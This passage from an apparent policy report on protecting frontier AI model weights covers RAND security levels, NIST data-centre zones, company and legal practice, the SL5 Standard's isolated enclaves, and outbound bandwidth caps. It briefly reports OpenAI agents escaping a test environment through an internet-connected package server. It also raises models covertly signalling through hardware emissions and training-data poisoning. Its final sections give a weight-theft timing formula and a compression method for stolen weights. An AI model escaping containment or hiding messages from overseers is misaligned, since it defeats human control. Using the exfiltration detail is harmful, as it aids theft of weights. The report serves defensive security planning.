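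| SL3 | In a few centrally managed places, on machines with no less secure uses | Through interfaces that resist copying, or on an isolated network | For people running their own code: under 1% of the weights per year | 2 |
| SL4 | In physically separate setups with a defined set of connections | Through simple, specialised hardware | For all connections together, enforced by hardware: 5% per year | 4 |
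| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, or inside sealed devices that can run the model but not release the weights | In person, except for essential production use | From the isolated network, by any route: 50 gigabytes per month | 8 |

The biggest change comes between SL3 and SL4. An SL3 company can use firewalls, permissions and well-written software to separate the weights from the rest of its network. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It suspects standard cloud services can't meet SL4, although a cloud provider might offer a special arrangement.

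The limits on outgoing data cover different things at each level, so a larger figure does not necessarily mean a looser limit. The 1 per cent limit at SL3 applies only to one kind of research access, while the 5 per cent limit at SL4 covers everything that leaves, including replies to customers. The SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month is surprisingly high, since it allows 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 per cent of a two-terabyte model. But it includes discs that people carry out by hand. Removals should be rare, and several people have to approve each one. The SL4 limit also still applies to data sent over any cable.

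A model completely isolated under SL5 can't serve customers. RAND proposes solving this with the sealed device in the table, which would hold the weights and do nothing except run or fine-tune the model. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

### NIST's four zones

RAND's benchmark starts from the weights and works outwards. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, start from the data centre instead. Their paper is a NIST draft, SP 800-239, which the agency opened for public comment in July. It adapts NIST's earlier work on supercomputers and divides an AI data centre into four zones:

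- The access zone connects the data centre to the outside. It includes the AI gateway, which receives requests and passes them to the right servers, and the machines that transfer large datasets.
- The computing zone contains the AI chips that train and run models, with very fast links between them.
- The data storage zone holds training data and finished models.
- The management zone contains the systems that administrators use to schedule jobs, configure machines, control accounts and watch for attacks.

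A customer's question enters through the gateway, which can filter it, count it against a usage limit and record it. A server in the computing zone produces the reply, which goes back out through the gateway. The server must already have loaded the weights from storage into its chips' memory. The computing zone therefore also holds the complete weights whenever the model is in use, so a strong boundary around the storage zone is not enough.

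The gateway is more exposed than the login machines of an ordinary supercomputer because it accepts long, free-form text from many people, and traditional permission checks are often inadequate for such requests. In some applications, such as serving AI agents, there is also a gateway inside the computing zone. Guo and Tomlinson want companies to monitor gateways closely wherever they are, and mention that some high-security data centres could limit the rate at which data passes through the gateways in both directions.

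An attacker could also get around the boundaries between zones through the baseboard management controller, a small extra processor in nearly every server that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system and has its own network connection to the management zone. An intruder who controls it can change the server's most basic software, and some malicious code at that level survives even if the company reinstalls everything else. An attacker could therefore take control of the AI chips through the management network even if the firewalls between the chips and the office were perfect.

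Sharing hardware gives attackers another route. If the memory of an AI chip isn't properly cleared after a job, the next customer may be able to read what is left. Attackers can also break out of the virtual machine or software container meant to confine them. RAND's rule about dedicated machines removes most of this danger, but many data centres make money by sharing their chips among customers.

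Some companies now train one model across several data centres. The secure network then has to include the long-distance cables between them, where attackers may be able to intercept the traffic.

The size of these facilities also makes attacks harder to spot. In the largest data centres, hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour, so unusual behaviour is common. This is a problem for SL3, which relies heavily on software that detects unusual behaviour.

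Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres lack their own established security standards, guidelines and best practices. RAND's SL3 standard, which appeared a month later, fills part of that gap. Guo and Tomlinson's draft is preliminary, and its recommendations are general, such as zero trust, better logging and human approval before a model goes into production. It covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to other work. It is most useful to a company deciding how to separate its weights as a list of routes that its plan might have overlooked.

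### What companies say they do

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) counts twelve companies that have published policies on severe risks from their models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These policies describe how a company will test for dangerous abilities and what security it will apply. Along with occasional blog posts and press reports, they are the main public source on company practice, but they describe companies' intentions more than their actual networks.

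OpenAI gave one of the more concrete accounts in a June 2024 blog post on its research infrastructure. Several people had to approve access to the storage that held sensitive weights, and private links connected that storage to the research environment to reduce its exposure to the internet. Machines in the research environment could contact only approved internet addresses. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security further by keeping some technology on offline computers, requiring fingerprint scans at certain doors, and blocking outside connections unless someone had approved them.

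These are sensible SL3-type measures. They also resemble the test environment from which OpenAI's models escaped in 2026.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels tied to RAND's scale: SL2 for models that could give substantial help with serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

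In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its "ASL-3" security measures, a set of more than 100 controls that included two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing bandwidth. The measures were aimed mainly at non-state attackers and excluded sophisticated insiders and state operations directed specifically at the company. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its security was still not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level either. Since SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminals, this suggests that Anthropic did not fully meet it.

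A company's most capable model is often one it has not yet released. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that such internal models should have protection at least strong enough to stop a standard state operation (OC4). It describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an apparent exception among company policies because the framework accepts that internal models may need more security than public ones.

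### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattacks. The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice explains how to do this. Companies that sign the code must state which attackers they are defending against, and these must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, which roughly corresponds to RAND's OC3.

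For unreleased weights, the code's measures are close to the SL3 benchmark. They include a register of every device and place that holds the weights, encryption, security reviews of any software that can access the weights, and interfaces that limit output or otherwise make copying difficult. A company may choose other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies most strictly to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't specify a level of security, so a company with a modest plan complies as long as it describes the plan honestly and carries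 it out.

Neither law explicitly requires defences that would stop a foreign intelligence service.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not independently verify the report. Free Press Journal quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying that the two are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against China.

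The rating is plausible because it fits Anthropic's own admission in August and is near the top of the range that Thiergart estimated for most frontier companies in May 2025. But a single number for a whole company may hide a serious gap. A company slightly below SL3 could be missing some paperwork, or it could have a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server. The press accounts don't specify which controls were missing.

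Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that Protothema, a Greek news site, reported. Anthropic said that countering advanced state attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that required companies and governments to cooperate. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

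An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited the use of its development computers, according to ynet's Hebrew-language report *חשש בארה"ב*. ynet adds that there was no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

A six-week delay hurts a company competing to release the best model, and Rosen's recommendations would hurt it more. She wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

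Such a requirement could start with SL3, because RAND has written out the controls. RAND estimates that implementing them takes six to twelve months, so a company that began when the standard appeared would finish between February and August 2027. SL4 would require physically separate machines and specialised hardware, so a company couldn't reach it just by changing settings on its existing network.

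## The SL5 Standard's Weight Enclave

RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5 calls for a completely isolated network, but companies still have to work out how to build one and do research on it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started in March 2025, is trying to specify how to do both. Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators contribute to the technical work.

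The group published version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues updated the web edition on 4 June without changing the version number, and it now has 43 controls. They rewrote the rule on vetting staff but did not change the rule that isolates the weights, which the SL5 Task Force's *Isolation of System Components* sets out. In July, NIST (2026) scheduled Thiergart to present the standard at a workshop on AI data-centre security, in the same session as RAND's SL3 controls. The Task Force is extending NIST's own catalogue, but a talk does not mean that NIST will adopt the standard.

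The draft standard is meant to let companies reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch it on within six months of deciding to. It therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. Later versions will add the many ordinary controls that a high-security network also needs.

The most drastic feature of the design is that a covered model has no connection to customers. This is because the Task Force expects the main intended user, a company close to automating AI research, to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. In May 2025, Thiergart still considered it an open question whether inference could continue at SL5. The draft allows inference, but only for the company's own staff and systems.

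### A network inside a network

The design has an outer and an inner boundary. The outer one surrounds the SL5 Network, where the company develops, trains and uses its most capable models. The inner one surrounds each Weight Enclave within that network, which holds covered models and every system that needs to read their weights. Data from outside first goes to a separate staging area.

| Domain | What it contains | Which code may run | Connections |
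|---|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Data, code and software from outside, awaiting checks | Screening software | Physically separate from the internal systems, which receive only data that passes |
| SL5 Network | Researchers' computers, less dangerous models, most experiments | Unreviewed code in confined machines; mostly approved code elsewhere | None to the outside; encrypted links between the company's own sites |
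| Weight Enclave | Covered models and the systems that train, run or study them | Only tested and signed code | A controlled crossing to the SL5 Network, with a cap on outgoing data; no direct link to another enclave |

Four NIST controls define these boundaries. The Task Force uses SC-7, boundary protection, to prohibit all external connections to the SL5 Network. NIST asks organisations to choose how to separate their public-facing machines from the rest, and the Task Force marks this choice "not applicable" because the SL5 Network has no public-facing machines.

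SC-32, system partitioning, makes each Weight Enclave a separate physical and logical domain. According to CSF Tools' *SC-32*, none of NIST's standard baselines include this control. A company could therefore meet even the baseline for high-impact systems without partitioning its systems this way.

Under SC-7(21), training, inference, fine-tuning, and research into the model's internal workings belong in the enclave. Each enclave must be in a single facility. CM-7(5) requires machines in the enclave to block any program that isn't on an approved list.

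Code enters the enclaves and replies leave through a narrow managed interface, so the Task Force's description of them as air-gapped is a little misleading. The true air gap is around the SL5 Network. The Task Force hasn't decided how much space to put between an enclave and its surroundings. It lists a separate rack, a separate room and a separate building as options, which would cost very different amounts.

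### Bringing new training code in

Suppose a researcher at the company's San Francisco office wants to change the way a covered model learns.

1. The researcher writes the new code on the SL5 Network and tries it on a smaller model there. If it needs a software package from the internet, the package waits in the staging area until automatic screening clears it. When the screening software flags something or can't reach a decision, a person may have to review it.
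2. The company tests the finished code on the assumption that a foreign state may have tampered with it. It then adds a digital signature, a string of data computed with a secret key. Anyone can use the signature to check that the code hasn't changed since the company approved it.
3. The code enters the enclave through the managed interface.
4. The machines inside check the signature before they run the code.

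If the code crashes, the researcher can't log in to inspect it, because the Task Force bans interactive coding in the enclave. An error report has to come out through the capped connection. The researcher then corrects the code, and the company tests and signs it again. The Task Force doesn't estimate how long this takes. If one round took four hours, a researcher would get two attempts in a working day, compared with perhaps dozens on an ordinary network.

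Large datasets can enter the enclave easily because the cap applies only to outgoing data, but their contents are more of a problem. An attacker could plant examples in training data that teach the model a hidden behaviour, or write text that fools an AI system into approving bad code. The Task Force wants companies to screen everything a model might read, but admits that current methods can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker. A signature shows only that the company approved the code, so the enclave will run signed code even if the reviewers missed something.

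### Running an experiment that the model designed

The covered model has to run inside the enclave because it needs its weights to produce a reply. When it designs an experiment, it writes the code as text, which leaves through the managed interface. To save bandwidth, the company can first remove the notes that the model wrote while thinking. A confined machine in the SL5 Network then runs the experiment and returns the results. Alternatively, the covered model could send out only a rough plan, and a weaker model on the SL5 Network could write the code.

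The experiment runs outside the enclave because nobody has fully reviewed its code. If the code is hostile, it is on a machine with few privileges and no weights, in a network without an internet connection. OpenAI's agents had an easier way out in July 2026 because the package server they could reach was connected to the internet.

The staging area is the closest equivalent to that server, so it matters how data gets from there into the SL5 Network. The Task Force requires physical separation but doesn't specify whether people carry the data across on drives or send it over a cable. An ordinary two-way cable would bring back much of the risk that the air gap is supposed to remove.

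This arrangement suits experiments on small models, but an experiment that changes or examines the covered model itself has to run in the enclave, with signed code. An automated researcher might write a hundred versions of a training program overnight, then wait for people to test and sign them. The company could speed this up by letting AI do the testing and signing, but a model would then decide which programs may run next to its own weights. The draft doesn't resolve this problem, although it was written mainly with automated research in mind.

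### Moving a checkpoint to another enclave

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. To continue training at another site, staff have to copy the checkpoint onto an encrypted drive and carry it there, because the cap makes sending such a large file through the SL5 Network impractical.

Two people must authorise any sensitive operation on the weights, and one of them must be a custodian, who holds the highest of the Task Force's five clearance levels. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them, so that neither can act alone. For transporting the weights on a drive, the draft specifies little beyond "appropriate physical safeguards". A careful company would presumably send two people with the drive and deliver the key separately.

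This is the only approved way for a complete set of weights to leave the building. It is stricter in principle than RAND's 2024 benchmark, which has a limit of 50 gigabytes a month, but it allows larger transfers. If RAND's limit applies to transfers between two enclaves, moving two terabytes would take 40 months. The Task Force has a good reason to allow larger transfers, since a company with all its copies in one building could lose them in a fire. But each trip gives a thief a chance to steal the drive or swap it for one with altered weights.

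### The building

The physical rules come mainly from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US government's specification for rooms where people handle its most sensitive intelligence. The Task Force divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone contains anything with network access to protected information, including researchers' desks. A Black Zone may be in the same building but has no network path to that information.

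The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone must form a closed shell, without gaps where pipes and ducts enter. The shell must muffle conversations. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must not open. Phones and other wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment must stay outside.

Each entrance is a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person slipping through. If an alarm goes off, ICD 705 allows guards five minutes to respond if sensitive material is in the open, and 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. A data centre running a model would probably fall under the five-minute rule, because nobody can lock away the weights while the chips are using them.

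Red Zones also need shielding to block the radio signals that computers give off, and equipment that stops an attacker from learning about the computations through the power supply. For the enclaves, the Task Force adds shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. One reason is that an advanced model might learn to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions. The Task Force is still considering whether a cheaper, less effective rack would be enough.

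Cables that carry a Weight Enclave's traffic out of a Red Zone need a hardened conduit with alarms. Government rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the Task Force requires it for encrypted traffic too. Such a conduit is practical between neighbouring buildings, but one between a San Francisco office and a data centre in another state would be hundreds of kilometres long. If the model's replies to that office count as enclave traffic, this requirement rules out the remote offices that the Task Force elsewhere permits.

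For links between sites, the Task Force requires at least two encryptors in a row, made by different suppliers, so an attacker who knows a flaw in one product still has to get through the other. This follows the US National Security Agency's (NSA) "Rule of Two". If either encryptor fails, it should block all traffic. The Task Force hasn't yet worked out how to provide spares without weakening the link's security.

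Under the SL5 Standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager inspects and accredits such a building, whereas in government an agency would do it. That person may come under pressure to approve a building when an expensive training run is waiting to start. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* includes the question of whether this kind of self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

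Much of this is difficult to add later. TIME's *Exclusive Report* (April 2025) covers a study by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. The brothers spent a year on it and visited a large company's data centre with former special forces soldiers. Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody could upgrade them to the necessary security level.

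### Who may enter

The March draft lets only people with the highest clearance, SenL-5, enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including repair technicians, needs a SenL-5 holder beside them throughout the visit. Two authorised people must also be present at all times. In a large data centre, where hardware fails every day, escorting technicians would take up a lot of SenL-5 holders' time.

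The rule causes more trouble in the offices. Since all access points to the SL5 Network must be in Red Zones, a researcher who only runs small experiments would need either the same clearance as a custodian of the weights or an escort all day. The Task Force may not have intended this, because the vetting rule in its June update applies to unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, which cover a much smaller area.

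To get a clearance, employees fill in a private version of the US government's long background questionnaire. At the two highest levels, the company also interviews them and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But a company can use only sources that private businesses can lawfully access, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff. A foreign intelligence service could also prepare a job candidate for these checks.

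Requiring two people gives limited protection if the two can arrange to work together. If a company has 50 custodians, each with a 1 per cent chance of secretly working for someone else, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one does and about a 9 per cent chance that at least two do. The rule therefore makes a successful insider attack only about four times less likely. Assigning partners at random helps, because any two particular custodians have only a 1 in 1,225 chance of being drawn as a pair.

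The June update gives companies two ways to screen staff. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff, and the private system for companies without such a partnership. The Task Force considers the government's checks stronger, but they require the government's participation and perhaps a new law.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships can include help with vetting.

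Relying on government vetting could also prevent some of a company's best researchers from doing their jobs, because many of the engineers aren't US citizens. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that companies couldn't replace them and that government clearances took too long for the industry. Just Security reports that, before the memorandum, officials had suggested barring foreign employees from access to frontier models, until the industry objected.

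### Training across several sites

The ban on direct links between enclaves is awkward for companies that train one model at several data centres. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes different examples, and after every step the groups combine their gradients, the numbers that indicate how to adjust each weight. The gradients for a two-terabyte model also take up about two terabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, the sites would have to exchange gradients more than 8,000 times a day.

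The Task Force mentions one way around this, which it calls speculative. Sites could exchange gradients once a day on encrypted drives during reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Each site could generate and score many attempts before it needed gradients from the others.

A courier can carry enough data. Delivering 14 terabytes a day averages 1.3 gigabits per second, and the courier can bring more drives if necessary. But the updates are always a day old. The copies of the model diverge in the meantime, and combining them may undo some of what each has learned. A daily exchange in both directions between two sites would also require 730 deliveries a year, each carrying something close to a complete model or a valuable part of one, which would make transport a serious problem.

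The standard could instead allow a fast link between enclaves and rely on encryption to protect it. The Task Force isn't sure that any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the strongest states, even with several approved encryptors, and it is asking outside experts for advice. It left this question open in June. Until someone answers it, a company that follows the standard has to fit each large training run into one facility, so the building's size and power supply limit the size of the models the company can train.

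### Would a company do this, and would it work?

One critic with a background in formal security expects that nobody will implement the standard. In their experience, organisations ask for the highest level of protection, balk at what it involves, and settle for something much weaker that they treat as equivalent. The isolation alone would put companies off, and so would the rules about suppliers. The critic also doubts that any measures could protect a file in daily use for two years if stealing it were one of a major state's top intelligence priorities.

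Thiergart concedes much of this. She said in a 2025 talk that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, and that strong containment would only give people time to find something better. She hoped at least to make attacks by states much more expensive. The SL5 Standard likewise claims only that its defences could plausibly stop the strongest attackers. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether SL5 would work than about whether companies will adopt it.

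She also agrees that copying government practice wouldn't suit AI companies. Dividing information into small compartments would slow research too much, and few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. The remote offices in the draft are meant to deal with this by letting researchers stay in San Francisco, although they would have to work in a windowless room without a phone.

The Task Force's main reply is that companies don't have to take on the full burden now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the goal as giving companies the option to adopt SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Companies would prepare the parts that take years and postpone the restrictions on daily work until a model is dangerous enough to justify them. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national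 effort with a similar aim.

*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an essay addressed to companies' heads of security, argues for starting early because productivity would suffer far more if a company waited for an emergency and then forced its engineers to use whatever it could put together quickly. With more time, the company could try an isolated network in a new office and fix the worst annoyances first. One developer who worked on an air-gapped network for about six years found it annoying but manageable.

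This is a reasonable answer, but to have the option, a company must pay for shielding, vestibules and special chips whether or not it ever uses them, and it must notice in time that it needs them. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so a standard that companies can meet in 2028 or 2029 may come too late for its main purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

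MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a 2026 page from a research training programme, describes plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier companies and to measure how productive researchers are behind an air gap. Those measurements would be more useful than impressions, because the argument about adoption is largely about how much speed a company would lose. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly still at around SL3.

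### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that tests of unreleased models had led each of them to weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. These are flaws in the underlying mathematics, so careful programming can't fix them. The companies didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said that the public was in no immediate danger and that NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the NSA had called the discoveries a "significant threat" earlier that week.

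The Rule of Two offers little protection here. It guards against a mistake by one manufacturer, but two manufacturers may well use the same standard algorithms. A mathematical weakness in those algorithms would then defeat both encryptors. The March draft sets the level of testing the encryptors must pass, but it doesn't specify their algorithms or require the two devices to use different ones.

How much this matters depends on the type of cryptography. In symmetric encryption, both ends use the same secret key. Public-key cryptography lets two machines agree on a key over an open line and makes digital signatures possible. Post-quantum standards mainly replace public-key methods, so the companies' advice to switch suggests that the weaknesses are in those methods, although the companies haven't confirmed it.

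In that case, a checkpoint on a drive could still be safe, because the company would normally encrypt it with a symmetric method and custodians could carry the key separately. But if the company sent the key electronically under public-key encryption, someone who had copied the drive might be able to recover the key and the whole model.

The links between sites are more exposed, because encryptors commonly use public-key methods to agree on their keys. The cap should keep complete weights off these links, but they still carry code, results and researchers' conversations with the model, which may reveal ideas that stay valuable for years. The NSA warns that attackers are already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

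A cable between distant sites runs through territory that the company doesn't control, so only the encryptors keep outsiders off the SL5 Network. An attacker who broke the encryption on a live link could read the traffic and might also be able to impersonate one of the sites, which would leave the network without an air gap in any useful sense.

Forged signatures would be even worse, because the machines in the enclave run any code with a signature that passes verification. The attacker would first have to deliver the code to the managed interface, possibly through a link whose encryption had been broken. Walls and guards would not help against this attack, but the outbound cap would, because the hardware limits the connection's speed even if the encryption has failed.

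The NSA cautions that the signature checks built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A company ordering chips in 2027 for a data centre that opens in 2028 therefore needs to ask for post-quantum signatures now. This fits the Task Force's approach of starting with whatever takes longest.

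The new standards may also need to be replaced eventually. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that Anthropic became somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the mathematics behind two of them after one of its models found a new approach to it, although the method poses no practical threat. Some experts recommend combining several kinds of cryptography, and others stress making the cryptography easy to replace.

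Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric encryption method. The full version, which protects real systems, remains secure against the attack.

The Task Force could extend its Rule of Two from suppliers to algorithms, so that the two encryptors on a link never depend on the same kind of algorithm. One could use symmetric keys that custodians deliver by hand. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, before any SL5 data centre is likely to open. A company that doesn't want to depend on cryptography between sites can keep its whole SL5 Network in one place, but its researchers would then have to work there too.

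## Limiting how much data can leave

An attacker who takes over the servers that run a model can usually read its weights, but still has to get a very large file out of the data centre. A cap on outgoing data slows this down, however the attacker got in. If only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes over its network, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*.

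In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Greenblatt suggested that a company might be able to limit outgoing data enough to stop an attacker who controlled every inference server from extracting the weights, and still serve its customers. If customers need too much data for such a low limit, the attacker would still have to use a large share of the outgoing bandwidth, which is hard to do without being noticed.

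A cap is also simple to enforce, because a device can count bytes without interpreting them. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, argues that a limit on the links between AI chips requires measuring only the amount and rate of traffic, while a network tap typically has to analyse the content.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits on outbound data introduced with ASL-3 in May 2025 as "preliminary" and more experimental than the other new controls, many of which followed established practice elsewhere. The company's security systems can block traffic that uses an unusual amount of bandwidth.

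Anthropic didn't claim that these first limits made theft impossible, but it expected to lower them over time, until even an attacker who had compromised much of the company would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. In the meantime, setting the limits made attacks easier to detect, because the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed only that its bandwidth limits make the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to notice. The August report still listed the limits among ten security controls, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so the bandwidth limits may have exceptions that outsiders don't know about.

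Anthropic's public accounts don't give the rate either, and without it nobody outside the company can calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold the number, since attackers would like to know it, but a low enough cap would work even if it were public.

In 2025, Anthropic described the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, in case it needed them. By May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, according to updates to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, though without matching physical security. It also reported that it planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. For now, it relies on outbound limits in a connected network to protect its most capable models.

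### The hardware cap in the SL5 Standard

NIST's SC-7(10) requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to test regularly whether they can. Most of the techniques NIST suggests involve recognising an attack, for example by checking that traffic has the expected format or by looking for infected machines that report to an outside server. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 Standard keeps several of these techniques and adds a physical limit on the bandwidth out of each Weight Enclave. Hardware enforces the limit, so it holds even if nobody detects the attack or the intruder has an administrator's password.

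The draft doesn't specify a rate, so each company has to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The rate should be low enough that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long for the attacker. Limiting the rate only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where they aren't, Thiergart and colleagues require other controls.

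How well a cap on outgoing data protects the weights depends on who uses the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 5,000 employees would receive 55 gigabytes a year, less than 3 per cent of a two-terabyte model. With a cap slightly above this, sending out the full weights would take decades.

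A popular chatbot, by contrast, might send 30 kilobytes a day to each of a hundred million users. That is three terabytes a day, more than the whole model. If a company applied RAND's SL4 limit of 5 per cent of the weights per year to all the service's output, it could serve only about 9,000 people. The company could cap each group of servers separately, so that an intruder in one group could use only that group's share, but the full service would still send out more than the size of the weights every day.

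The SL5 Standard avoids this problem because its covered models have no outside customers, but they may have many AI agents. If 10,000 agents each sent a million tokens a day out of the enclave, at roughly four bytes per token, the total would be 40 gigabytes a day and would reach two terabytes in 50 days. An automated research company could therefore break the standard's assumption even with no outside customers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, and combining or trimming results before they leave. A company would have to do this thoroughly to keep a low cap on outgoing data.

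### How long a theft takes

Brown and colleagues consider an intruder who has already taken over an inference server and can read the weights, but isn't there in person to plug in a drive. The company inspects outgoing traffic, so the intruder hides pieces of the weights in replies to accounts under the intruder's control. The time this takes, in days, is

T = M / (k × E × N × s)

where

- M is the size of the model
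- k is the factor by which the intruder compresses it
- E is the data sent to each user per day
- N is the number of accounts the intruder controls
- s is the share of each reply that can carry hidden data

Brown and colleagues express compression as c, the fraction of the original size that remains, and multiply M by c. This makes c equal to 1/k, so a model compressed 16 times has k = 16 and c = 1/16.

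In the simplest case, the intruder controls all outgoing data and doesn't need to hide anything, so E × N × s is the total amount of data that can leave per day. At 1,000 gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte model takes one day to steal, or an hour and a half if the intruder compresses it 16 times. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, it takes 100 days, or about six days with compression. A cap that seems safe based on the model's full size can therefore be far too high if the intruder compresses it.

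Brown and colleagues also give rough figures for an attack on a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights that fill 3.6 terabytes. They assume that attackers control up to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 per cent of 100 million daily users, and can use up to a tenth of each reply for hidden data. The table shows the formula's results for the upper end of these figures, with and without their assumed 32-fold compression.

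| What each user receives per day | Data per user | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same, plus one image | 1.5 megabytes | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 30 megabytes | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

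If the company has a fixed chance p of noticing the attack each day, an intruder who needs T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1 per cent. For a service that sends only text, this gives the intruder a 0.2 per cent chance of success without compression and an 83 per cent chance with it.

Some of these assumptions favour the intruder. Running 200,000 fake or stolen accounts without arousing suspicion would be hard. With 1,000 accounts, stealing the compressed model through text alone would take about 100 years, although adding one image per user per day would reduce this to two years. If the company had a 1 per cent chance of noticing each day, the intruder's chance of success would fall from 83 per cent to 15 per cent. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a busier intruder may be easier to detect, and that someone might notice the computing work needed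 to compress the weights on the victim's own servers, but their model includes neither effect.

The type of output matters even more than compression in this table, and a company has some control over it. Many services use separate systems to generate images or speech. Brown and colleagues suggest putting these on machines physically separate from those holding the language model's weights. The language model then only has to send out text, so the company can cap its connection at what text requires. This doesn't help if the model being protected produces the images or video itself.

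### How far a thief can compress the weights

A company that rounds its 16-bit weights to eight or four bits to save money needs the compressed model to work immediately. A thief can wait. Brown and colleagues therefore designed a method that damages the model more and repairs it after the theft:

1. Split each layer's weights into small groups and replace each group with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, called a codebook. The thief only needs to send the codebook and the number of each match.
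2. Subtract this approximation from the original weights and compress the remaining error the same way, one to four times in total.
3. Store a scaling factor for each group.
4. After the theft, rebuild a full-size model and train it briefly on other text.

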